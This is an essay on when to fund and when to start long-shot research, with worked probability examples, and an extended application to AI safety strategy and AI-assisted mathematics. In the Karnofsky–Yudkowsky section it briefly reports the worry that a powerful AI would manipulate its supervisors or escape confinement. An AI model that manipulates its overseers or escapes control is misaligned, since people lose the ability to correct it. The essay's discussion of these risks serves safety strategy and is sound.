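If ten independent approaches each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Each extra approach adds less than the one before, because it makes a difference only if all the others fail. The tenth raises the total by only 3.9 percentage points, so success has to be worth about 26 times the cost of the tenth approach to justify funding it.

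The benefit is much smaller if the approaches tend to fail for the same reason. Suppose all ten depend on one assumption about physics that has a 20 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 50 percent chance of working, and if it is false, none can work. Each still has a 10 percent chance on its own, but the chance that at least one of the ten works is only about 20 percent. Even the fourth approach adds just 1.25 percentage points to the chance of success, so the prize would have to be 80 times its cost to justify funding it. A group in this position should test the assumption, or fund an approach that doesn't need it, before paying for another variation.

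The economist Richard Nelson, who worked on this problem for the US Air Force, concluded in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, when nobody knows which design is best and when prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer 2011) retells an example from Nelson's 1961 article, in which a prototype of a fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The prototype has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it reveals a poor design, which needs another $100 million and 50 months.

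| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Building a second prototype at the same time saves money as well as time, because it often spares the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Nelson valued each month saved at $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best number. He did not consider building them one after another. Scherer added that strategy in the last row and showed that it is the cheapest but also the slowest. With each month valued at $1 million, its total cost is about $146 million, compared with $137 million for three at once. Working in parallel is therefore useful mainly because it saves time.

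Scherer also found that it makes sense to back more approaches when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. It is usually best to begin with a few and add more if they fail. In one of his examples, each project has a 5 percent chance of success and the aim is a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The cheapest schedule has 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the following periods. All 60 projects may be needed, but an early success would avoid the larger batches later on.

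The best-known case is the American atomic bomb programme. In May 1942 officials had five ways of making fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million. They decided to support all five, and four went into production. Scherer notes that the rankings changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favourites, but it proved too difficult, and officials cancelled its production plant within a year. Material for the Hiroshima bomb came from the other favourite, gaseous diffusion, combined with electromagnetic separation. If officials had backed only the centrifuge, they would probably have had no uranium bomb in 1945.

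That success came from a wartime project with enormous resources, and people remember it because it worked. Scherer knows of no systematic evidence on how often organisations use parallel approaches, or how often the extra ones prove useful. An approach can also miss a deadline and succeed later, as the centrifuge did when it became the preferred method of poorer countries.

### When the long shot should come first

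Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, proved that someone who can try only one approach at a time should not always start with the one most likely to succeed.

He imagined a row of closed boxes, each with a known cost of opening and known chances of containing various prizes. The searcher opens as many as she likes but keeps only the best prize. For each box, Weitzman calculated a reservation value, which is the size of a certain prize that would make her indifferent about opening the box. Suppose she already holds a prize z. A box that costs c and has a probability p of containing a larger prize R would improve her position by R − z with probability p. She is indifferent when p × (R − z) = c, so the reservation value is

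z = R − c/p

His rule is to open the box with the highest reservation value first and to stop when the best prize found so far is higher than the reservation value of every unopened box.

Suppose one approach has a 10 percent chance of a prize of 100, another has an 80 percent chance of a prize of 40, and each costs 2 to try. The riskier approach has a reservation value of 100 − 2/0.1 = 80, and the safer one has a reservation value of 40 − 2/0.8 = 37.5. The riskier approach should therefore go first, even though its expected gain on its own is only 8, compared with 30 for the safer one.

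Someone who starts with the safer approach should try the long shot afterwards whether or not the safer one works, because even if she already has 40, a 10 percent chance of gaining another 60 is worth more than the 2 it costs. She therefore always pays for both. If she starts with the long shot and it succeeds, she can skip the safer approach and save 2. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains Weitzman's example in the same way, saying that the searcher learns more about what to do next by opening the seemingly worse box first.

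The order makes little difference in this case. Starting with the long shot gives an expected gain of 35.0, compared with 34.8 for starting with the safer approach. Leaving out the long shot would reduce the gain to 30, so trying it at some point matters much more than trying it first. The difference is similarly small in Weitzman's example, at 56.3 for the better order and 55.9 for the other.

The rule also depends on conditions that long research programmes often don't meet. The searcher must be able to return to the safer approach later, which she can't do if each takes 20 years or a deadline is close. The approaches must also be independent, and Weitzman warned that his rule does not readily extend to cases where one result changes the odds of another. If all the approaches lead to the same prize, the searcher should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per dollar,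 so a long shot should go first only if it is very cheap. This applies to three routes to the same fusion plant, but not to a choice between modestly improving solar panels and developing a radically better kind, where the prizes differ.

### Do funders avoid long shots?

Szilard had first wanted to look for a chain reaction in 1934, five years before he borrowed the $2,000. He planned to test all 92 elements one by one and thought £2,000 would be enough. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett had already told Szilard that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas in England". Blackett was right to doubt that Szilard would find support, but beryllium, the element Szilard was proposing at the time, was also the wrong one.

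More systematic evidence suggests that his experience was not unusual. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied more than 100,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health made between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways: whether the work had extreme outcomes, whether it disrupted its field, and whether the investigator had moved away from her earlier work or stood out from others in the field. By all four measures, the institutes renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, after allowing for differences between investigators, institutions and grants. The gap was larger for new investigators.

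The reviewers may still have judged well. A project with a 10 percent chance of success will usually have no results to show, so a reviewer who renews grants based on results will reject most such projects, even if all of them were worth trying. Either way, a researcher who needs a renewal to keep her laboratory open has a strong reason to avoid a 10 percent approach, however valuable success would be.

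Reviewers may also mark down unusual proposals before any results exist. In a randomised experiment with medical grant proposals, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* found that evaluators gave novel proposals lower marks, perhaps because they expected them to fail more often. A policy brief from the Research Council of Norway lists several other studies that found a similar bias, including a study of the council's own reviewers. Researchers who studied a Swiss funding scheme wrote in Research Professional News that applicants with a history of novel work were less likely to win money, but that they had not shown whether the panels were wrong.

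Novelty and risk are different, since a new idea can be nearly certain to work, but the indirect evidence on novelty is consistent with the direct evidence on risk. If funders avoid long shots, the best ones still unfunded are probably better than they would be if funders competed for them. This doesn't show that any particular rejected proposal was good, because most of the bad ones were rejected too.

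### Is it really 10 percent?

The estimated probability is often a guess. Fermi seems to have produced his on the spot. People also say "10 percent" as a polite way of calling something unlikely. If the true chance is 1 percent, the benefit of success must be ten times as large to justify the same effort.

Uncertainty about the 10 percent estimate does not by itself count against an approach. Suppose the approach costs $10 million and success is worth $100 million, so that it only breaks even at 10 percent. The researcher thinks the real chance is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent. If she has to decide now, only the 10 percent average matters. But if she can first find out which it is, she will drop the approach at 1 percent and gain an expected $9 million at 19 percent, so the information is worth $4.5 million. She should be willing to pay more for it when she is less sure of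 her estimate.

A more serious problem is that people choose the projects that look best, and these include many whose prospects they have overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose ten projects are each worth 100, and estimates of their value are typically off by 30 in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 146 on average. Whoever picks that project will usually be disappointed, even if the estimates as a group were unbiased.

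The curse is especially strong for long shots, because poor approaches usually outnumber promising ones. Suppose 1,000 proposals include 100 with a true chance of 10 percent and 900 with a true chance of 1 percent, and an assessor puts each in the correct group 80 percent of the time. She will label 260 proposals "10 percent", but 180 of these will have a true chance of only 1 percent. The average chance of success among the 260 is 3.8 percent, so the prize must be about 27 times the cost to break even, instead of ten times. If she were right 95 percent of the time, her "10 percent" proposals would succeed about 7 percent of the time.

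Medical trials offer some evidence of this kind of optimism. Investigators usually plan a trial to have an 80 or 90 percent chance of detecting the benefit they assume. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, a study of trial planning, found positive results in only 25 of 50 trials, including 10 of the 15 with industry sponsors and 15 of the 35 started by investigators. The true share may be lower still, because the study excluded 31 trials with no available result for the main outcome. But some shortfall is desirable, since a trial has little point when the answer is already clear. Fifty trials are also too few to measure the optimism precisely.

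The remedy is to move each estimate towards the success rate of similar projects, and to move less reliable estimates further. A company that thinks its new drug has a 30 percent chance of approval should start from the success rate of similar drugs, about 10 percent, and ask what it knows about its drug that the makers of failed drugs did not know about theirs. Approaches to an unsolved problem often have no close comparison, so their estimates should move a long way.

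### When "it might work" becomes an excuse

A person can defend almost any project by saying that it might work and that the benefits would be enormous. This argument is hard to refute, and the larger the claimed benefits, the lower the chance of success it seems to require. Someone who accepts it for one approach will struggle to reject it for many others with equally large claimed benefits.

The best protection is to ask the project's supporters which early result would lower their estimate, and by how much. Suppose an approach has a 10 percent chance of working, and there is a test that it would pass 90 percent of the time if it can work and 30 percent of the time if it can't. By Bayes' rule, passing raises the chance to 25 percent and failing lowers it to 1.6 percent. The approach would fail the test 64 percent of the time. After a failure, the prize would have to be at least 64 times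 the remaining cost to justify continuing, so most projects should stop.

A supporter who can't name any such test is asking for money without a way to learn whether she is wrong. Her approach could still work, since some ideas are hard to test early. But funding it in stages no longer helps, so she has to meet the ten-times standard on the whole cost, with an estimate that nobody can check along the way. She should also have to explain why her approach deserves the money more than others whose supporters could make the same argument.

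Szilard passes this test fairly well, because he changed his mind in both directions as the evidence changed. He suspected beryllium because its published mass implied that it could break apart, and he gave it up when the figures behind this proved wrong. He then experimented on indium, which also failed. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction because he could not make it work. When he learned a few weeks later that uranium had been split, he cabled to cancel the letter. His story is still a poor guide to how often long shots succeed, because hardly anyone publishes the reminiscences of people whose long shots failed.

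### Why 10 percent is not a tiny probability

Some philosophers distrust expected value because of cases where the probabilities are extremely small. Suppose a stranger asks for $10 and promises in return to save a trillion trillion lives by magic. You might put the chance that this is true at only one in a trillion, but the expected number of lives saved for $10 is still a trillion. If you lower the probability, the stranger can promise to save more lives. Philosophers call this case Pascal's mugging, and many think that any theory on which you should pay must be mistaken.

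An approach with a 10 percent chance of success is worth backing if the benefit of success is a little more than ten times the cost. People can often check a claim of that size against the benefits of similar successes. A critic might call this the same mistake as accepting the mugger's offer, only on a smaller scale, but that offer depends entirely on a value that nobody can check.

A 10 percent chance is also easier to check than a tiny one. A funder who backs 22 independent approaches at 10 percent each has a 90 percent chance of at least one success, so if all of them fail, she has good reason to doubt her estimates. At one in a trillion, the same test would take more than two trillion attempts. Errors in a 10 percent estimate are also more limited. If the true chance is a third of the estimate, the prize needed to justify an attempt rises from 10 times its cost to 30 times. An estimate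 of one in a trillion could be wrong by a factor of a million without anyone noticing.

People often act on chances of 10 percent or far less. They insure their houses against fire, though the chance of one in any year is much less than 1 percent, and few would ignore the doctor in Rabi's example, who warns a patient of a 10 percent chance of dying. A rule that dismissed every chance of 10 percent or less would have stopped most new drugs before their first human trial.

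If 1,000 people work on an approach with a 10 percent chance of success, each may raise that chance by only about one in 10,000. But each person also gives up only a thousandth of what the group gives up, so the small probability alone doesn't make the work comparable to the mugger's offer. If they contribute equally, each person's work is worth doing under the same condition as the whole project, which is that success is worth more than ten times what they all give up together.

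## Should the difficult approach be started now or later?

An approach with a 10 percent chance of success is worth pursuing if success would be worth more than ten times the cost, but it may be better to start it later. Researchers who wait may have better tools and understand the problem better, but they will have less time left.

### A ten-year project with an uncertain deadline

Suppose a project takes ten years, has a 10 percent chance of success, and is useful only if it finishes before a certain technology arrives. If the time until the technology arrives is exponentially distributed with a median of 20 years, the chance that it arrives more than ten years from now is 2^(−10/20), or 70.7 percent. A team that starts now therefore has about a 7.1 percent chance of succeeding in time.

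If the team waits five years, it will finish in year 15, and there is a 59.5 percent chance that the technology will take longer than that. Waiting is better only if it raises the success chance above about 11.9 percent, because 11.9 percent of 59.5 percent is 7.1 percent, the same overall chance as starting now. The table also covers two other medians and a longer wait.

| Median wait for the technology | Chance of succeeding in time, starting now | Success chance needed after waiting 5 years | Success chance needed after waiting 10 years |
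|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5% | 20% | 40% |
| 20 years | 7.1% | 11.9% | 14.1% |
| 40 years | 8.4% | 10.9% | 11.9% |

A ten-year project may be pointless if the technology could be only five years away, since success would have to be worth more than 40 times the cost. But anyone who still thinks the project worthwhile should start at once rather than wait for better tools, as some people argue, unless five years of progress would double its chance of success. If the median forecast for the technology is 40 years away, even a small improvement justifies the wait.

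The lead time doesn't affect these thresholds because, with an exponential distribution, the chance that the technology arrives in the next five years is the same however long we have already waited. With a median of 20 years, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 3.5 percent of its current value, for example from 10 to 10.4 percent. If the team instead knew that the technology would arrive in exactly 20 years, it could wait almost ten years and still finish in time, but any longer delay would make the project worthless.

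The thresholds are somewhat too high for expensive projects. There is a 16 percent chance that the technology will arrive during the five-year wait, in which case the team saves the whole cost of a project that would have failed. If success is worth 20 times the cost, the threshold falls from 11.9 to 10.6 percent. Better tools may also shorten the work. If a five-year wait cuts the lead time from ten years to five, the team loses nothing by waiting, because it finishes on the same date as if it had started now.

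### Waiting for a faster ship

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, studied the effect of faster tools on its own, using a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, describes his example. At 150 kilometres per second, about ten times the speed of the New Horizons probe as it passed Pluto, the trip would take 12,000 years. A crew that left now would probably find that a later, faster ship had overtaken it. If speeds double every 100 years, a crew that waits t years will arrive after

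t + 12,000 / 2^(t/100)

years in total.

| Years of waiting | Years of travel | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| 635 | 147 | 782 |
| 690 | 100 | 790 |
| 900 | 23 | 923 |

Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy as putting the best departure date about 635 years from now. After that, another year of waiting shortens the trip by less than a year, so crews that leave later arrive later. In general, waiting no longer leads to an earlier arrival once the trip takes less than about 1.44 times the doubling time.

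The answer depends heavily on how fast the technology improves. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) found that top speeds doubled every 15 years between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 probe. At that rate, a crew should leave now if the trip would take less than about 22 years at today's speeds. If it would take 100 years, the crew should wait 33 years and would arrive 55 years from now. Heller does not claim that speeds will keep growing at this rate.

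The same rule applies to computing. Gottbrath and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that computers double in speed every 18 months. As *Computational Asteroseismology* reports, they concluded that nobody should start a computation that would take more than 26 months on current machines. For the ten-year project, waiting leads to an earlier finish if better tools double the speed of the work in less than about seven years. If tools affect only speed, this holds even when the deadline is uncertain, because the team that finishes earliest has the best chance of meeting it.

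In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a multi-year effort to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude then completed such a proof in 11 days, working largely on its own and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard's team could have waited if a checked proof were all that mattered. But Claude might have taken much longer without the methods mathematicians had spent years developing for putting such a long proof into Lean.

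A reader of Centauri Dreams made a similar objection to Kennedy. In 1982 the reader ran a computation for a year on a $100,000 machine. A $400 home computer could later do it in under two hours, but if the reader had waited, they would have learned nothing in 1982. And if all customers had waited for faster computers, nobody would have paid to develop them. A small team can assume its tools will improve whether or not it waits, but a whole field often can't.

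Kennedy also warns against waiting for an unforeseeable breakthrough. He thinks travellers should rely on the overall growth rate, because a discovery in one area is unlikely to change it much. This is reasonable advice for starships, but the Fermat proof suggests that tools for a narrower kind of work can improve far more suddenly.

### Work that has to happen in order

One reason to start early is that some work has to be done in sequence, which Ord calls "serial depth" in his 2014 essay on the timing of labour. If a research problem takes ten steps of a year each, and each depends on the one before, a hundred people who start nine years before the deadline will miss it. They could do the same ten years of work in about five weeks if it divided into a hundred equal, independent parts.

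Ord was less sure of this factor than of any other in the essay. The examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years early, and he could not tell how much earlier deep research needs to begin. That probably depends on whether the steps of the research take a fixed time. Faster computers can shorten a sequence of calculations, but not a ten-year study of a drug's side effects.

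The main reason to wait is that the further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what will help, which Ord calls nearsightedness. Suppose a team has a 50 percent chance of picking a question that will turn out to matter if it chooses today, but a 70 percent chance if it chooses in five years. Waiting then makes the project 1.4 times as likely to be useful. That justifies the wait if the technology's median arrival date is 20 years away, where the required factor is 1.19, but not if it is five years away, where the required factor is 2.

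Nearsightedness matters less for money, political influence and trained people, because they can be redirected when the real problem becomes clearer. These resources also grow, which is why Ord wanted to build the field first. He still saw a role for some early research, which can show whether a risk is credible, earn the respect of academics who might later join, and give donors and recruits something concrete to support. The main value of such research is its effect on later work, so a project can be worth starting early even if its own results are likely to become obsolete.

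### Commitments that people cannot undo

Economists have studied a similar choice in business. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Robert Pindyck points out that companies usually can't recover money once they have invested it, but can often delay investing. A company that delays can learn more about prices, costs and demand before it decides, and the value of being able to do so is called the option value of waiting. Pindyck and Avinash Dixit developed the theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*.

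The usual rule, to invest when the expected benefits exceed the costs, leaves out the value of waiting. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel showed in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) that, under reasonable assumptions, a company may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

Suppose a laboratory would cost $80 million and have no resale value. Its results are equally likely to be worth $160 million or $20 million, after allowing for the chance that the technology arrives first. Building it now has an expected gain of $10 million. If the government can learn the true value in five years, it will build only if the results are worth $160 million, for a gain of $80 million. There is a half chance of this, so waiting has an expected gain of $40 million, or about $34 million after allowing for the 16 percent chance that the technology arrives during the wait. Waiting is therefore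 much better, even though building now passes the usual test of having a positive expected gain.

Waiting helps only if the information will arrive whether or not anyone builds the laboratory. If only research can show which value is right, the government will learn nothing by waiting five years and should pay for a small trial instead. A government that waits keeps its $80 million but cannot recover the five years, so the case for waiting weakens as the deadline gets closer.

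The argument for waiting applies much less to hiring researchers than to constructing buildings. Three researchers who spend a year on a difficult approach can move to another and keep most of what they have learned. Someone persuaded by Dixit and Pindyck might therefore delay building the laboratory but hire the three researchers now.

### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky in 2013

At an October 2013 meeting about MIRI's strategy, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about when to attempt some of the hardest problems in AI safety. Yudkowsky wanted to work out, before anyone built a very powerful AI, what goals it could safely have. He distrusted plans to have people supervise the AI instead, because he expected it to manipulate them.

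In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky agreed that people would have to solve these philosophical problems, but trying in 2013 seemed "kind of weird" to him. He expected progress in AI to provide much better tools and many chances to run tests that were still impossible. He contrasted the "laboratory of pure theory" with one "where you're able to poke your AI".

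According to the summary that MIRI published with the approval of everyone at the meeting, Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop faster, and be harder to control, than people would like. By the time the tools were much better, there might be no time left to use them. He also said it was unclear whether anyone could build an AI that was extremely helpful with these problems and still safe.

MIRI's other reasons for starting early resemble Ord's exceptions. Muehlhauser said that technical research attracted stronger researchers than strategy work did, and that academics received it better. He also expected some insights about strategy to come only from trying to solve the technical problems. Even if the early theory proved useless, it might bring in people who would do better work later.

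Karnofsky's position was reasonable given the dates people expected at the time. If the time until the technology arrived was exponentially distributed with a median of 30 years, in line with the surveys Ord cited in 2014, delaying a project from 2013 to 2026 would reduce its chance of finishing in time by about a quarter. Waiting would therefore be better if 13 years of progress raised the chance of success from 10 percent to more than 13.5 percent.

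Transformative AI now looks likely to arrive earlier, with Ord's median about 12 years away. If that wait is exponential, a ten-year project started in 2026 has a 56 percent chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. The same project started in 2013 would have finished in 2023. Waiting was the better choice only if a project started now has at least about an 18 percent chance of succeeding when it finishes in time. If AI has cut the lead time from ten years to two, 11 percent is enough. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how far AI can speed up this kind of research.

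### What AI can do for research in 2026

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude made progress on a related problem, but according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

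In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) called the solution an incredible accomplishment. On 20 November, little more than three months after Claude's failure, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

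This is strong evidence for Karnofsky's view of the tools. If a safety researcher in 2013 had written down a precise mathematical conjecture and put off proving it until 2026, she might have saved most of a career's work. Even Yudkowsky's worry about unsafe helpers is weaker for proofs, because a computer can check 17 million lines that no person has read. He said at the meeting that it doesn't matter where a proof comes from, as long as the source is not a hostile superintelligence that can escape its confinement.

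But proving a stated theorem is different from finding the right question. Riemann stated his hypothesis 167 years before anyone proved it, whereas in 2013 nobody had an agreed statement of what a safe AI would have to satisfy. Even with the Riemann hypothesis, a person helped decide where to look. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

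A checked proof can also leave people without an explanation. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians can still use the result because they know exactly what it states. People who relied on a proof that an AI was safe would also need to know that the proof defined "safe" correctly, which a proof-checker can't verify.

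Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) shows how hard it is to write down a goal. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible. Pursuing that goal would produce many wrong solutions, so he adds that someone must verify them. Verified solutions may still be incomprehensible, so he adds that mathematicians must be able to understand them. Yudkowsky feared the same kind of gap between what people want and what they tell an AI to do, but with much worse consequences. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that the Fields medallist Maryna Viazovska thinks the value of mathematics lies in asking meaningful questions and understanding the answers.

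Some evidence suggests that AI contributes less to that part of the work. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compared public accounts of AI research with the human literature on 11 long-standing problems. The AI accounts concentrated on closing problems and recombining them, while the human papers included more about methods, their limits and openings for further research. The difference may partly reflect how people write, since a company announcing a solution has less reason to list open questions than a mathematician writing for colleagues. The study also provides no direct evidence about safety research.

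At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky estimated that a problem would already be 50 or 80 percent solved by the time MIRI had made it precise enough to hand to academics. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in English would be enough. If Yudkowsky's lower figure is right, and AI cannot help state the problem but can do everything afterward almost instantly, a ten-year project takes five years. Under Ord's median, the success chance needed to justify having waited until 2026 is then about 13 percent, compared with 11 percent for a two-year project and 18 percent for a ten-year one.

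That suggests a division of labour that neither man proposed, in which a small group could have started stating the problems in 2013 and left the long proofs for later. The group would still have risked choosing the wrong problems, since AI developed from the neural networks that Yudkowsky had dismissed at the same meeting. Karnofsky's laboratory would have helped with this, because researchers can now test their ideas on real systems instead of guessing what they will be like.

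Yudkowsky was right that the time might be short. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, about twice the previous estimate. The AI Futures Project's forecasters are even more confident that very capable AI will arrive by about then. An AI that can do most safety research can probably do most other AI research too, so the best tools for Karnofsky's plan may arrive just as progress becomes fastest. With those tools, people could do years of safety work in months, but only if the work does not have to wait for slow experiments or for people to understand the results.

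So far, the evidence supports Karnofsky on problems that someone has already stated precisely, and Yudkowsky on problems that still need years of human thought. It doesn't show whether the early theoretical work was worth the effort, because that depends on how likely the work was to find the right questions.

### Slow projects in a fast field

Some people still argue for starting work that will take decades, as a writer who posts as Tsvi does in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. Tsvi uses "AGI" to mean a system that can work out how to solve new problems much as humanity does, and so have very large effects on the world. Tsvi gives AGI a 3 to 10 percent chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and puts the median around 2075. Tsvi thinks current systems lack some important ideas that only a few original thinkers are likely to supply, one after another,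 so adding researchers can't speed up progress much.

Tsvi also has an argument that doesn't depend on a late median. Suppose ten funders each have $1 million and agree that the first million spent on quick projects would do 7 units of good, while the first million spent on slow projects would do 3. If each funder backs the best item on the same list, all ten choose quick projects. If returns diminish as Cotton-Barratt assumed, the tenth million does only 0.7 units of good, less than a quarter of the 3 units it would have done as the first million spent on slow projects. Researchers may then stop proposing slow projects because nobody funds them, and funders may conclude that there are no good ones.

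A third argument is that safety research can do almost nothing to help if AGI arrives early. Tsvi believes that if AGI comes within five years, nobody will have learned to control it and everyone will die. On this view, people should work on whatever helps in 20 or 50 years, even if they think early arrival is likely. But the argument requires near-certainty that nothing done now could help if AGI comes early. If work aimed at early dates has even a modest chance of preventing disaster, a high probability of early arrival makes that work valuable.

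The slow project Tsvi favours most is making people more intelligent, so that they can solve the safety problems that present-day researchers can't. If the method works only before birth, the first such people will need around two decades to grow up after it is developed. Suppose the whole project takes 25 years and has a 10 percent chance of success. The table gives its prospects under three forecasts, which use somewhat different thresholds for advanced AI. The figures for Tsvi and Ord are interpolations.

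| Forecast | Chance that AI takes more than 25 years | Chance of succeeding in time | How many times its cost success must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsvi | about 80% | 8% | 12 |
| Ord | about 33% | 3% | 30 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | about 10% | 1% | 100 |

Even under Kokotajlo's forecast, the project could be worthwhile if success would prevent a catastrophe. But a project with a 1 percent chance of success is harder to defend than one with an 8 percent chance, and other approaches with a 1 percent chance may be much quicker or cheaper.

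The evidence of 2026 also weakens Tsvi's reasons for expecting AGI late. Tsvi says language models do well at tasks that are quick, easy to score and well covered by examples. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for 167 years, so there was no proof to copy. But the task was easy to score because Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so part of Tsvi's claim still holds. Redwood Research likewise expects the fastest gains in tasks that are easy to check and need little original thinking, though METR has found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too.

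*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a later debate between Tsvi and Abram Demski, who largely accepts the picture in *AI 2027*. Tsvi argues only that AGI within ten years is not extremely likely. This claim is weaker and easier to believe than a median of 2075, and it is enough to justify some slow work if hardly anyone is doing it.

The strongest candidates for an early start are slow projects that better tools can't speed up much. If AI will soon do most of a ten-year programme of calculations in a few weeks, starting it now gains little. But children will still take about 20 years to grow up, so each year of delay in starting a project that depends on this postpones its results by about a year.
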